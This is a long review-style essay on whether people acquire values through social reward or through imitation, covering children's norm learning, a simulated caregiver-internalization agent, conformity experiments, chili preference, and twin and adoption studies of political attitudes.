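None of these findings rules out an inborn norm psychology, because an inborn system could also need conversation to develop. But Heyes gives good reasons to doubt the usual evidence for one. All societies have norms, but they also face similar problems and may have solved them in similar ways. Norms are very important, but so is reading in many societies, and reading is too recent to have its own inborn system. Children also confuse what is common with what is required. After hearing that most members of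 a group listen to one kind of music, children between 4 and 13 disapprove of a member who listens to another kind, and some say it isn't allowed. An inborn system for detecting rules ought to be better at telling rules from habits.

The main objection is that evolution should have turned such a useful gadget into an instinct. Children whose genes helped them learn norms with less teaching would have had an advantage, so the need for teaching should have shrunk over many generations. Heyes replies that even the fear of snakes doesn't seem to have become an instinct. We are born quick to notice snakes, but we seem to learn and unlearn the fear of them like any other fear. Genes may similarly have made us attentive to faces and sensitive to social rewards without giving us a special system for norms.

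Heyes and Byrnes therefore agree that people are born sensitive to social rewards, but they may disagree about how psychopaths differ from other people. Byrnes guesses that low alertness weakens psychopaths' social rewards, while hunger and most other drives work normally. Heyes cites evidence that their general learning is impaired. If psychopaths learn poorly even when the reward is food or money, weak approval reward can't fully explain the difference.

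### Why approval is a cheap teacher

Boyd and Richerson treated reinforcement as a form of individual learning and contrasted it with learning from others. Individual learning can be very dangerous, since a person who learns about mushrooms by eating them may die. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that reinforcement is much less harmful to the learner when it comes from other people. A scolding causes a child some distress but teaches the child to avoid a poisonous mushroom without eating it.

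Approval also makes credit assignment easier. If a farmer's crop fails, the cause might have been the seed, the soil, the weather or something the farmer did months earlier. An experienced neighbour can show disapproval while the farmer is still making the mistake, so the farmer's brain has a much better chance of weakening the right habit.

This works only if the neighbour knows what to do and wants the farmer to succeed. The paper therefore looks for a setting where approval could have been fairly trustworthy before elaborate norms existed. It draws on the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who argues that human ancestors were already cooperating about 1.8 million years ago. When a group hunts together, everyone can see who takes too much when the meat is shared, and they have weapons to use against bullies. Parents then have good reason to approve when their children share fairly, because a greedy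 child may grow up to be excluded from the hunt or attacked.

The paper also suggests that people could learn to value approval itself. A mother's moods affect her child even before birth, through hormones and other chemicals in her body. Later, a happy caregiver tends to bring food and warmth, and an angry one makes unpleasant noises. The child learns these connections the same way she learns that chocolate is nice and flames hurt. In time she values a parent's happiness for its own sake. On this view, approval can be a powerful reward for nearly everyone without being an inborn one.

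If other people's approval is rewarding, it can sustain practices whose practical results are hard to judge. Kantu farmers in Indonesian Borneo treat the behaviour of birds as a sign of where to sow. Henrich thinks this helps them by making their choices more random. Otherwise they might, for example, sow in a place that has just flooded because they think another flood is unlikely. Hong and Henrich suggest that people practise divination because they believe that it works, or that they lose little by trying it. The paper adds that neighbours approve of those who consult the signs and disapprove of those who try something else. A failed harvest does little to change this, because people can always blame it on a badly performed ritual.

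This explanation also predicts that such practices will weaken when the approval stops. Steven Hassan, a former cult member who writes about cults, advises families to get their relatives away from the group, because with enough distance many come to see its beliefs as irrational. But people often keep their childhood norms for decades after leaving home, so a theory based on approval has to explain why these norms last.

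### A simulated learner whose caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built a learner to study this problem. It moves around a grid of five squares by five that contains three obstacles and a green goal square. A simulated caregiver rewards it for reaching the green square, and later leaves. The learner tries to maximise its total reward over time, and at each step its reward is:

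U = R_e + P × R_s + (1 − P) × R_i

R_e is the reward from the environment. Here it is only a small penalty, −0.045 for each move forward. R_s is the social reward, 0.4 when the learner reaches the green square. P is 1 while the caregiver is present and 0 after she leaves. R_i is an internal reward that replaces R_s once she is gone.

Suppose the green square is five moves away. While the caregiver is there, going to it earns 0.4 − 5 × 0.045 = 0.175, ignoring the slight discount on later rewards. After she leaves, a learner without an internal reward gets −0.225 for the same trip, so it would do better to turn on the spot, which carries no penalty. In the simulation, this learner soon stopped going to the green square.

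The other version of the learner works as follows:

1. While the caregiver is present, it stores the social rewards it receives, along with the situation and the action that led to each one.
2. It trains a neural network to predict the reward from the situation and the action. Since most actions earn nothing, it trains on a balanced mixture of rewarded and unrewarded examples.
3. After the caregiver leaves, it uses the network's predictions as R_i, and goes on learning from them as it did from her.

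If the network correctly predicts 0.4 at the green square, the trip is worth 0.175 again. A learner with this network kept reaching the square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

The internal reward also helped the learner cope with new surroundings. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained it for 6,000 rounds on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and gave it grids with five. After another 6,000 rounds of learning from its own predictions, it did significantly better than a copy that had stopped learning when the caregiver left. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of a learner that still had a caregiver. This is probably because recognising a good outcome is easier than planning a route to it. Similarly, a person who moves abroad may know at once which meals would break her family's rule, but still have to work out where to shop.

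Rong and Kleiman-Weiner got similar results with a helping task. The caregiver rewarded the learner when another agent reached the green square, which it could do only if the learner moved a boulder out of the way. After the caregiver left, the learner with an internal reward kept helping, and the one without it stopped.

Internalization can also go wrong. When the network had only a twelfth of the usual training data, the learner's internal rewards rose after the caregiver left, but it reached the green square less often. It had found loops on the grid that its network mistakenly rated as good. What the caregiver rewards also matters, because praise for moving the boulder might have taught the learner to value moving boulders rather than helping. Children can similarly come to care more about saying "sorry" than about the person they have hurt.

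These results show that internalizing a caregiver's rewards would solve the problem, but not that people do it. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner built the learner to treat its own predictions as rewards, and they trained its network only on rewards given while the caregiver was present. If the network had kept learning after she left and treated her absence as a reward of zero, its predictions would presumably have faded. For Byrnes's theory to avoid the same problem, people would need some way to distinguish "my mother no longer minds" from "my mother isn't here".

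### Two ways to acquire a new goal

Other people might also give someone a new goal without using social rewards. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) compares two processes that could make a person value something for its own sake. One is conditioned reinforcement, which makes money and other learned reinforcers rewarding. The other is imitative incentive learning, in which a person sees somebody else pursuing something and starts to want it too.

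The evidence for conditioned reinforcement is strong, at least in animals. Rats that have often seen a light just before getting food will later press a lever that only turns on the light. They might do this because they still expect food, so researchers made the food unattractive by pairing it with a chemical that causes nausea. The rats kept pressing the lever, which suggests they had come to value the light itself.

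In another experiment, rats learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After the researchers made the food unattractive, the rats stopped responding to the light but still responded to the tone. The further a goal is from the original reward, the less it may depend on that reward. This could help explain why people still want things like good marks or a spotless kitchen when those things no longer bring any obvious benefit.

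The usual formula for this kind of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner rule, corrects the value of the light by a fraction α of the prediction error, just as the child's estimate for declining the sausage changed after each hug. The rule also describes how value fades. If the light is worth 0.8 and α is 0.1, ten presentations without food reduce its value to about 0.28. Rats do eventually stop working for such a light, but a reaction that has disappeared in one place can return in another, so the value may not have gone completely. Rigoli also cites evidence that people acquire most of their ethical values when they are young and largely keep them as adults, which doesn't look like steady fading.

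It is less clear how conditioned reinforcement could produce abstract values. Rigoli imagines someone who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and obeying her parents. Her brain might detect what these have in common, leading her to value respect for tradition in general. Rigoli calls this speculative, because researchers have studied conditioned reinforcement mainly with things like lights and tones.

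Imitative incentive learning would explain the girl who copied her older brother without getting any praise for it. To demonstrate it, an experimenter has to make sure the observer does nothing that could earn a reward and the object has no earlier link with anything the observer wants. Rigoli thinks the best evidence comes from a study of children aged three to five. At first, earning plastic discs for correct answers didn't improve their performance. They then watched other children receive discs while working on a task. Afterwards, they did better when they could earn discs themselves.

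Rigoli concludes that the children had adopted a goal they saw in others. This seems plausible, but they may also have wanted to be like the other children, in which case the disc was a means to a social reward. Few studies have separated these possibilities, and researchers don't know how long goals adopted this way last.

The two processes can have opposite effects. If a child sees a classmate get into trouble for stopping work on some maths exercises, she may learn to keep working. But she may also conclude that her classmate dislikes maths, and start to like it less herself. Instruction might work through either process, since a child who hears "we don't eat pork" learns both what will earn approval and what her parents want. Rigoli doubts that we can usually tell which process gave a person a particular goal.

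### How much does this leave to culture?

In a joint account, simple inborn rewards can build complicated values, as shard theory claims, but one has to study the community to know which values they will build, because many of a child's rewards depend on what other people admire. Cultural-evolution theorists have to concede that a norm usually needs some reward to take hold, and that some of the biases they describe may be effects of wanting approval. They will have to concede less if imitative incentive learning turns out to be common.

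Rigoli (2021), in *The psychology of ultimate values*, shows how an inborn taste for esteem could lead to very different lives. In this model, people choose an overall purpose according to how well it satisfies inborn wants in the situations they expect to face. Rigoli imagines Alexander the Great choosing between conquest, philosophy and luxury, with these chances of a rewarding experience:

| Purpose | On the battlefield | In the palace | In the public square | Average |
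|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.73 |
| Philosophy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Luxury | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.37 |

If Alexander expects to face each situation equally often and has no prior preference, conquest is the best choice. Once he chooses it, he pursues it for its own sake, even in the palace, where drinking would be more pleasant. But much of the reward for conquest is the admiration of soldiers and crowds. If they had admired philosophers instead, he might have spent his life in debate, even with the same inborn wants.

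But approval isn't the only inborn social reward in Byrnes's theory. Sympathy makes it unpleasant to see a friend suffer, whatever the local norms are. A culture can still teach people to be cruel, but it has to keep them from feeling sympathy for their victims. According to Byrnes, people may avoid looking at the victims, see them as enemies or as less than human, or persuade themselves that the victims are doing fine.

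Sympathy and approval also affect each other. The easiest way to stop feeling bad about a suffering friend is to look away, and Byrnes thinks one reason people don't always do so is that others admire compassion. Wanting approval can also stop people from acting on sympathy. Sympathy alone might tempt someone to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy friend's drink, but most people would be ashamed to do it. Culture therefore influences both how far people's sympathy extends and what they do about it.

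An inborn taste for approval therefore lets culture determine much of what people value, but not all of it. A norm that required parents to ignore their children's pain would be much harder to maintain than a ban on pork, because every cry would make parents want to respond. People can also choose, to some extent, whose approval they care about. A girl who finds her family's rules unbearable may look for friends who admire her for breaking them.

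## Experiments on whether people copy values or are rewarded into them

If people acquire values only through reward, nobody should hold a value before being rewarded for it, and a value that keeps hurting them should fade. Experimenters can look for exceptions to both predictions. If people simply copy values, they should do so whether or not approval follows, and agreeing with others shouldn't have the usual side effects of reward, such as making whatever else was present at the time seem nicer.

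### Children who enforce a rule they have just seen

For *The Sources of Normativity* (2008), Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello taught two- and three-year-olds simple made-up games. A puppet then asked to join in and made a mistake. In a comparison condition, the puppet did the same thing in a context where it broke no rule. Children of both ages objected more when the action was a mistake, and the three-year-olds did so more explicitly. They can't simply have disliked the action, since it was the same in both conditions.

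An adult had taught these children the game, so they might have picked up the rule from the adult's encouragement. Marco Schmidt and colleagues (2016) removed the teaching in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. Three-year-olds saw an adult do something with unfamiliar objects, and the adult gave no sign, in words or behaviour, that there was a right way to do it. The children still objected when somebody else did it differently, even though nobody had rewarded them for following this rule.

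Even if years of praise for following other rules had prepared children to do this, reward would explain only why they adopt rules at all, while what they happened to see would explain which rule they adopted. The experiments also measure protest, which is weaker than commitment, since a child who scolds a puppet for breaking a rule may break it herself as soon as she wants to. Heyes thinks the child may protest only because a result she is used to seeing didn't happen.

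Children also copy behaviour that nobody has presented as a rule. Rigoli discusses an experiment by Albert Bandura in which children watched an adult attack a doll. Nobody rewarded or punished the adult. When the children could later play with the doll themselves, with no obvious social reward, they were more likely to attack it than children who had seen no adult. Rigoli suggests that they inferred the adult wanted to damage the doll and adopted that goal. But hitting a doll may be fun anyway, and the adult may just have given them the idea.

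Seeing someone pursue a goal can also strengthen an existing want. In another experiment that Rigoli describes, people read about someone trying to earn money and then did a task of their own. Those who already cared about money pursued it harder after reading this than after reading about something else, while those who didn't care about it showed no such difference. To show that people learned to want something by watching others, a study therefore has to establish that they didn't already want it.

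### Copying steps that do nothing

Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) compared how young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children learned to get a treat out of a puzzle box. A demonstrator first poked a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing, and then used it to reach the treat through an opening in the front. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees and children tended to copy both steps. When the box was transparent, they could see that the stick only hit a barrier. The chimpanzees then mostly skipped the useless step, but the children kept doing it.

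Psychologists call this over-imitation. The treat can't explain the difference, because both species were offered it and the useless step only delayed it. But the children may have misunderstood how the box worked. Derek Lyons and colleagues (2007) argued that when children see an adult do something deliberately, they come to believe it is necessary. In their experiments, children kept copying useless steps when they thought the experiment was over, and even after an adult had told them to skip anything unnecessary. If they had only wanted to please the adult, the instruction should have stopped them.

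On that explanation, over-imitation is a mistake about how things work and tells us little about values. Ben Kenward (2012) found evidence that it is more than a mistake. Forty-eight children aged three and five watched an adult do a task that included an unnecessary step, and a puppet then left the step out. Most of the children protested, even after the puppet had succeeded without the step, so they seem to have thought one ought to do it anyway.

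This suggests how copying could produce a norm without anyone planning it. For example, a girl learning to make bread from her grandmother might copy every step, including one that does nothing, and then tell her cousin he is doing it wrong when he leaves that step out. Her grandmother's praise could strengthen the habit later, but the girl may already feel that there is a right way to make bread.

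### Learning to like a food that burns

Chili pepper is a good test of culture against primary reward because its active ingredient stimulates nerves that also respond to painful heat. Babies and most other mammals dislike it, but hundreds of millions of people eat it every day and enjoy it.

The psychologist Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller (1980) studied how children come to like chili in a village in the Mexican highlands. Small children ate mostly mild food, and their families gradually let them have more chili. Most came to like it in early or middle childhood. Their parents didn't appear to reward them for eating it, but the children saw older siblings and adults enjoying it at every meal.

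Rozin and Schiller also looked at the village's dogs and pigs, which regularly ate leftovers containing chili but showed no sign of preferring hot food to mild. Rozin and other colleagues had tried to teach laboratory rats to like chili, for example by adding it to their food in slowly increasing amounts, and had mostly failed. These results are a problem for the simplest reward explanation, that people like chili because it comes with a filling meal, since the dogs, pigs and rats had that experience too.

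People who like chili become somewhat less sensitive to the burn, but they still feel it. Many prefer their food about as hot as they can stand and say the burn is part of what they enjoy. This is a problem for the 2022 version of shard theory, in which reward builds new motives on top of inborn reactions that stay fixed. If the chili shard merely outweighed the pain, people should eat chili in spite of the burn. Learning seems instead to have changed the reaction itself.

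Reward could still play a part. A boy may feel proud of eating what his older brother eats, and he could gradually come to associate that pride with the burn. Rozin himself suggests that people enjoy noticing that their body is reacting to a danger that isn't real, as they do on a roller coaster. He calls this benign masochism. Culture might be needed only to get people to try chili often enough to discover that pleasure. Rozin and a colleague later reported on two captive chimpanzees that came to prefer hot crackers, so the ability to acquire this taste isn't uniquely human. The village study is therefore strong evidence against food as the reward, but only weak evidence against approval or excitement.

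### What happens in the brain when people disagree with a group

Brain imaging might reveal rewards that an observer can't see. In *Reinforcement Learning Signal Predicts Social Conformity*, Klucharev, Hytönen and colleagues (2009) scanned people's brains while they rated the attractiveness of faces. After each rating, participants saw what they believed was other people's average rating of that face. When they rated the faces again, their ratings had moved towards the group's.

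The review article *The neuroscience of social conformity* reports that when someone's rating differed from the group's, activity rose in the rostral cingulate zone, which responds to conflict, and fell in the nucleus accumbens, which is associated with expecting rewards. The brain responds similarly when a reward is smaller than expected. The stronger the response to the mismatch in ratings, the more likely people were to change their rating later. Klucharev and colleagues concluded that people conform through the same kind of process they use to learn from rewards.

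In a later experiment, *Downregulation of the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex Prevents Social Conformity*, Klucharev, Munneke and colleagues tested whether the first of these regions contributes to conformity or is merely active during it. They gave some of 49 female students 40 seconds of magnetic pulses that temporarily reduce activity there. Others received pulses over a different region or pulses too weak to have an effect. All of them then rated 222 faces on an eight-point scale, and a computer invented group ratings that were often two or three points higher or lower than theirs.

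Twenty minutes later, the women rated the faces again without seeing the group's ratings. Women in the two comparison groups moved their ratings 0.33 to 0.38 of a point towards the group's, while women who had received the full pulses to the frontal region moved theirs only 0.20 to 0.24. The chance of any move towards the group's ratings fell less, from about 43% to 38%. Despite the paper's title, the pulses reduced conformity but did not prevent it.

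This region contributes to conformity, but that doesn't make conformity a reward, because the regions involved also respond to things that are simply surprising. In *Testing the reinforcement learning hypothesis of social conformity* (2021), Levorsen, Ito and colleagues gave the same 25 people a conformity task and a reward-learning task. Both tasks activated several of the same regions, as the 2009 study would predict. But the detailed patterns of activity within those regions were largely distinct, and the study found no clear evidence that the two processes share a mechanism.

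The original result has also been hard to reproduce exactly. *Neural Mechanisms Involved in Social Conformity and Psychopathic Traits* reports that disagreement didn't produce the expected response in the cingulate zone. The nucleus accumbens became more active when people agreed with the group, which could mean that agreement is pleasant. That still fits a reward account, though a somewhat different one from the idea that disagreement registers as an error.

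People who conform may change their private opinions or only say what others want to hear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Following the Crowd* describes an experiment in which 14 young men rated 180 faces, saw made-up ratings attributed to their peers, and rated the faces again about half an hour later. Their second ratings moved towards the made-up ones, and activity changed in brain regions that track how much people value things. This suggests that their private opinions changed.

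But they may not shift for long. Yi Huang, Keith Kendrick and Rongjun Yu (2014) used a similar task and asked people to rate the faces again after one day, three days, a week or three months. The group's influence lasted no more than three days. People who keep a food law for sixty years must be getting something more than a single number on a screen, such as repetition, approval or reasons.

### Two ways to copy a choice

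Najar, Bonnet and colleagues (2020), in *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation*, tried to work out what changes in a learner who sees another person's choice. Participants repeatedly chose between two abstract symbols, one of which won a point more often than the other. On some turns they watched a demonstrator choose between the same symbols, but didn't see whether the demonstrator won. They thought the demonstrator was another participant, but a computer made the choices. A skilled demonstrator picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%.

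Suppose the demonstrator chooses symbol d. Let π(d) be the probability that the learner will choose it too, and Q(d) her estimate of its value. A number αᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly she imitates. In the decision-biasing model, the demonstrator's choice affects only what she does next:

π(d) ← π(d) + αᵢ × (1 − π(d))

In the value-shaping model, it changes the value she has learned:

Q(d) ← Q(d) + αᵢ × (1 − Q(d))

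The value-shaping rule has the same form as learning from a reward of 1, so Najar and colleagues call the demonstrator's choice a pseudo-reward.

Suppose both symbols start with a value of 0, so the learner is equally likely to choose either, and αᵢ is 0.2. Under decision biasing, one demonstration raises her chance of choosing d from 50% to 60%. After her next choice it drops back to 50%, because her values haven't changed. Under value shaping, the demonstration raises Q(d) to 0.2. If she chooses the higher-valued symbol with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), where x is the difference between the two values, her chance of choosing d is again about 60%, but the effect lasts until her own wins and losses overwrite it. A second demonstration would raise Q(d) to 0.36 and her chance to about 67%.

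The models therefore make the same prediction about the next choice but different predictions about the one after it. Earlier experiments strictly alternated between watching and choosing, so they couldn't distinguish the models well. Najar and colleagues let participants make several choices in a row and found that a skilled demonstrator still influenced the second choice as much as value shaping predicts. Even an improved version of decision biasing couldn't reproduce this. A third model, in which the learner works out what the demonstrator values and takes that into account, did better than decision biasing on this test but fitted the data less well overall than value shaping.

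The first two experiments had 24 and 44 participants. Value shaping described people best when the demonstrator was skilled. When the demonstrator was unskilled, a model that ignored the demonstrations did best. In a third dataset, from 302 people who watched recordings of real players, value shaping was the best of four models for an estimated 53% of them, compared with 25% expected by chance. In all three datasets, people learned more from their own wins and losses than from anyone else's choices.

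People could tell whom to imitate without seeing the demonstrator's results. Najar and colleagues propose that people trusted a demonstrator more each time the demonstrator chose the option they already thought was best, and a model that included this fitted the first two experiments better. In the third experiment, where the players' skills differed less, people imitated the better player more only if they had seen the players' scores on an intelligence test. This looks like prestige bias, since they relied on a sign of general ability.

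However, these results don't establish that people copied a value. Participants knew that each symbol was worth the same to both players, so a demonstrator's choice was a clue about where to find points. Rigoli objects that participants may have learned a better way to get what they already wanted. They mostly ignored unskilled demonstrators, which supports this objection.

### Is agreeing with others rewarding in itself?

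One way to measure a reward is to see what people will give up for it. Mistry and Liljeholm (2019), in *The Expression and Transfer of Valence Associated with Social Conformity*, taught 30 students how often each of six slots on a game board paid an imaginary dollar. The students then chose between two slots at a time, after seeing which one most players in an earlier group had supposedly picked. When both slots were equally good, they followed the majority 66% of the time. They were also more willing to choose the worse slot if the majority had chosen it.

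The size of this effect, measured in standard deviations, was 0.85 when the worse slot cost them 30 cents on average and 0.53 when it cost them 60 cents. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In the model that fitted best, the reward from a choice was:

reward = money + w × share of the group that agrees

The average w was 0.39, so the students behaved roughly as if full agreement were worth 39 cents. But the money wasn't real, and some students may have suspected that the majority knew something they didn't, even though the students could remember the odds almost perfectly.

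In a second experiment, another 30 students watched six named players, three of whom always agreed with the majority and three of whom never did. They rated the players who agreed between 6 and 7 out of 10 for likability and the others just below 4. A player's earnings had no significant effect on these ratings. This fits the idea that agreement is rewarding and that people come to like those they associate with it. It could also mean that people see someone who always disagrees as difficult.

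*Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) improved on this design in a study of 359 people. Participants played in groups of three, in real time and for real money. In each round, everyone chose between two shapes and then saw the others' choices and what both shapes had paid. Both payments came from the same range, so the others' choices contained no information about which shape was better, and copying them couldn't help anyone earn more. This deals with Rigoli's objection.

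People still copied the other players. After a loss, they were more likely to choose the same shape again if both other players had picked it than if neither had, although the effect in the first study was small, at 0.22. To test whether agreement had worked as a reward, Mauter and Liljeholm gave the screen a different background colour for each combination of winning or losing and agreeing or disagreeing. Rewards usually make nearby things more attractive, even irrelevant ones, so if agreement is rewarding, people should come to prefer the colours shown with it.

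In two studies, agreeing with others didn't affect how people felt about the colours. Money did, at least when they were playing for themselves. The best model of their choices treated money as the only reward and added a separate tendency to copy. It did better than a model in which agreement was a reward, and adding a reward for agreement to the copying model didn't improve it. Letting some participants play for charity, which might have made agreement feel more important, made no significant difference to their choices.

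This is the best evidence so far that people can conform without a reward, and it is more convincing than the 2019 result because the money and the other players were real. But the colour test wasn't very sensitive. In the second study, people preferred colours linked to winning only when they had won by disagreeing with both other players, and even then the effect was only 0.17. The test could easily have missed a weaker reward from agreement. The other players were also strangers, shown as icons on a screen, whom the participants would never meet. If approval is an inborn reward, its strength should depend on how much the other person matters, so a mother's approval should be far more rewarding than that of these strangers.

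Choices in short tasks like these are weak evidence about lasting values. Someone who has favoured a black-and-white shape for an hour has a value only in Pope and Turner's very broad sense. She hasn't defended it to anyone, felt guilty about abandoning it or taught it to her children. The experiments can identify processes that might contribute to lasting values, but not which of them contributes most over twenty years.

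### Cooperation needs both kinds of learning

Cooperation is closer to what people usually mean by a value. *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration* (Hou, She and colleagues, 2025) simulates players on a network who either cooperate or don't. A cooperator loses c for each of her k neighbours, and every player gains b from each neighbour who cooperates. Sometimes a player imitates her neighbours, with a slight preference for the more successful ones. At other times she tries the opposite strategy for a while and keeps it if she gains more than she did with the old one.

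Suppose that b is 5, c is 1, and a player has four neighbours, two of whom cooperate. If she cooperates too, she gets 5 × 2 − 1 × 4 = 6. If she stops cooperating, she gets 10, so a short trial teaches her to be selfish. But her neighbours may copy her. Once one of the two cooperators has also stopped, she gets only 5, less than the 6 she got by cooperating. A longer trial can therefore teach her to cooperate. Her rewards depend on whether other people copy her, so one can't simply add the effects of reward learning and copying.

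Hou and colleagues used this combined model to make sense of experiments that had seemed to conflict. In one, people who departed from what all their neighbours were doing mostly switched to selfishness, and cooperation fell below 30%. In another, they mostly switched to cooperation, which then persisted. The model can produce both patterns. It also reproduces the experimental finding that people's choices depend more on their own payoffs than on their neighbours'.

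Hou and colleagues compared the general patterns in their simulations with those in the experiments but didn't fit their model to individual players' decisions, so another model might do just as well. Their model can reproduce opposite results, which also makes it harder to refute. It does show that copying and reward can depend on each other even in a very simple game. But the players learn whether cooperation is rewarded, whereas a person who values cooperation would sometimes cooperate even when it isn't.

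### Is copying always rewarded on the inside?

Someone who thinks reward explains everything can reply to all these experiments that copying is itself rewarding. On this view, the three-year-old enjoys seeing things done the adult's way, and the gambler enjoys choosing the same shape as everyone else. But if the only evidence for the reward is that people copy, this reply only redescribes the result, and it would fit equally well if they hadn't copied, since we could say that copying wasn't rewarding enough. Mistry and Liljeholm similarly argue that we can't conclude that conforming is rewarding just because people conform, since they may only be correcting what looks like an error.

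The terminology has already caused some confusion. The copying term in Mauter and Liljeholm's winning model has much the same form as the value-shaping rule, because both move a learned value towards what others chose. Najar and colleagues call this a pseudo-reward, while Mauter and Liljeholm call it imitation without reward. The mathematics alone can't show which description is right. Najar and colleagues acknowledge that adding a reward, raising a value and making a choice more likely are equivalent in their task, because each choice has only one step. They suggest using tasks with several steps to separate them.

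The claim becomes testable once someone specifies what triggers the reward, as Triesch (2013) does in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*. He proposes that a learner first watches a tutor and builds a model of how the tutor's behaviour looks or sounds. When the learner then acts, her brain generates a reward based on how well that model captures the results of her own behaviour, so matching the tutor more closely brings a larger reward.

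If Triesch is right, a child who can't hear her own voice should have trouble learning to imitate a sound, because she can't tell when she has matched it. A child who can hear herself should get better with practice, even with nobody there to praise her. It is less clear how the idea applies to the girl who refuses pork because her brother does, because she has no difficult movement to get right and it isn't obvious what a refusal should look or sound like.

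A hidden reward should also have effects beyond the copying it is supposed to explain. People should be willing to give something up for it, as the students were for agreement. It should also make other things present at the time more attractive, which didn't happen with the colours. And if the reward comes from approval, it should weaken when the learner stops caring about the person she copies.

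One could apply the same tests to the girl and her brother. If she gave up a treat to keep eating as he does, grew fond of the café where they both turned down the bacon, and lost interest in the rule after a serious quarrel with him, it would be reasonable to say that copying him had been rewarding. If she did none of this and still refused pork, a hidden reward would explain nothing that copying didn't already explain.

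## What twins, migrants and cross-cultural comparisons show

Most of the laboratory experiments lasted about an hour, but people keep values for decades. Researchers can't randomly assign babies to families or countries, but they can partly separate the effects of genes, families and societies by comparing twins, adopted children and children whose parents moved abroad.

In 2022, Geoffrey Miller used twin studies to argue against shard theory. He said the theory treats people as nearly blank slates, born with a few crude rewards and otherwise shaped by experience, so it implies that genes should explain few of the differences between people's values. He cited a 2015 review of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, in which genes accounted for 49% of the differences on average. The family environment that twins shared typically accounted for very little.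 Most of these traits weren't values, but Miller also pointed to moderate genetic influence on political, religious and moral attitudes.

### How twin studies estimate heritability

Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait, within a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it measures how much people differ. If the heritability of conservatism is 0.5, genetic differences account for half of the variance in conservatism, but this doesn't mean that half of any one person's conservatism comes from her genes. People have two feet because of their genes, yet the heritability of the number of feet is close to zero, because most people with fewer than two lost one or both in accidents or in other ways that had little to do with genes.

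Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike in some attitude, the simplest explanation is their extra genetic similarity, which leads to these rough formulas:

heritability = 2 × (identical-twin correlation − fraternal-twin correlation)

shared environment = 2 × fraternal-twin correlation − identical-twin correlation

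everything else = 1 − identical-twin correlation

The last of these includes experiences that only one twin had, and usually errors of measurement too.

*Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) gives correlations from an earlier study that corrected for such errors. For right-wing authoritarianism, a preference for obedience, convention and collective security, the correlation was 0.88 for identical twins and 0.60 for fraternal twins. The formulas give a heritability of 0.56, with 0.32 for the shared environment and 0.12 for everything else. For social dominance orientation, the wish for some groups to rank above others, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.62, which give a heritability of 0.08 and a shared environment of 0.58. Other studies put heritability for social dominance orientation at about 0.3 and the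 shared environment at about 0.1, so estimates from a single twin study can be far off.

The formulas also assume that parents and friends treat identical twins no more alike than fraternal twins. If this is false, some of the extra similarity between identical twins comes from how they are treated, and the method overestimates the effect of genes. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) tested purely environmental explanations of why twins have similar political views and found little support for them.

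The formulas also assume that couples pair up at random, which biases the result the other way. In the earlier study, the correlation between the twins' parents was 0.45 for authoritarianism. If people choose partners who resemble them genetically, their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genes, so the formulas count some similarity caused by genes as an effect of the home.

Studies of twins who grew up apart avoid some of these problems. According to *Genes, Culture and Conservatism*, one such study, in Minnesota, estimated the heritability of conservatism at 0.56. An earlier large study of twins and their relatives in Virginia estimated 0.65 for men and 0.45 for women. So Miller seems right that genes contribute to differences in at least some of the attitudes people care about most.

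### Political attitudes before and after leaving home

Miller also argued that shard theory makes the wrong prediction about how heritability changes with age. He thought that if genes set up the reward circuitry before birth and later development comes from experience, heritability should fall as people grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood.

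Something similar may happen with politics. In *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (2009), Hatemi, Funk and colleagues combined repeated surveys of twins during childhood and adolescence with a survey of adult twins. They found no genetic influence on political attitudes before young adulthood. Between ages 9 and 17, the twins' shared environment, including what their parents taught them, became much more important. A sizeable genetic influence appeared in the early twenties among those who had left their parents' home, and remained stable throughout adult life.

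Steven Byrnes answered that a theory based on reward can easily explain this if people's genes make them find different things rewarding. A child whose inborn rewards would make her receptive to authoritarian ideas can't adopt them until she encounters them. As an adult she reads more, meets more people and moves around, so she is more likely to find the way of life that suits her. Her identical twin has the same inborn rewards and will tend to end up with a similar way of life. Byrnes added that the reward circuitry also changes with age, most obviously at puberty.

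This is a good answer to Miller's argument about age, but someone who thinks values are copied could give much the same answer. Children mostly have to copy their parents, while adults can choose whom to copy, and genes may influence that choice.

The pattern may not be general either. Kandler, Instinske and Bell studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27, expecting genetic influence to grow with age. It didn't grow significantly for authoritarianism or social dominance. Instead, experiences that twins shared with each other, but not with their other siblings, explained more of the differences in authoritarianism among the adults than among the adolescents. Kandler and colleagues measured each attitude with only four questions and compared different people at each age, so they could have missed a modest change.

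They also found that genes and upbringing overlapped for authoritarianism. Strict parents may pass on genes that make their children receptive to strict rules, and also raise them by such rules. When both influences act in the same direction, there is no natural way to divide the result between them.

### Adopted children

Adoption studies help separate the effects of genes and upbringing because adoptive parents raise a child without passing on any genes. The psychologist Emily Willoughby and colleagues (2021), in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. For most of the seven attitudes measured, both parents had influenced their children through genes and through the environment they provided. The genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, and the environmental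 effects were largest for general political orientation and egalitarianism.

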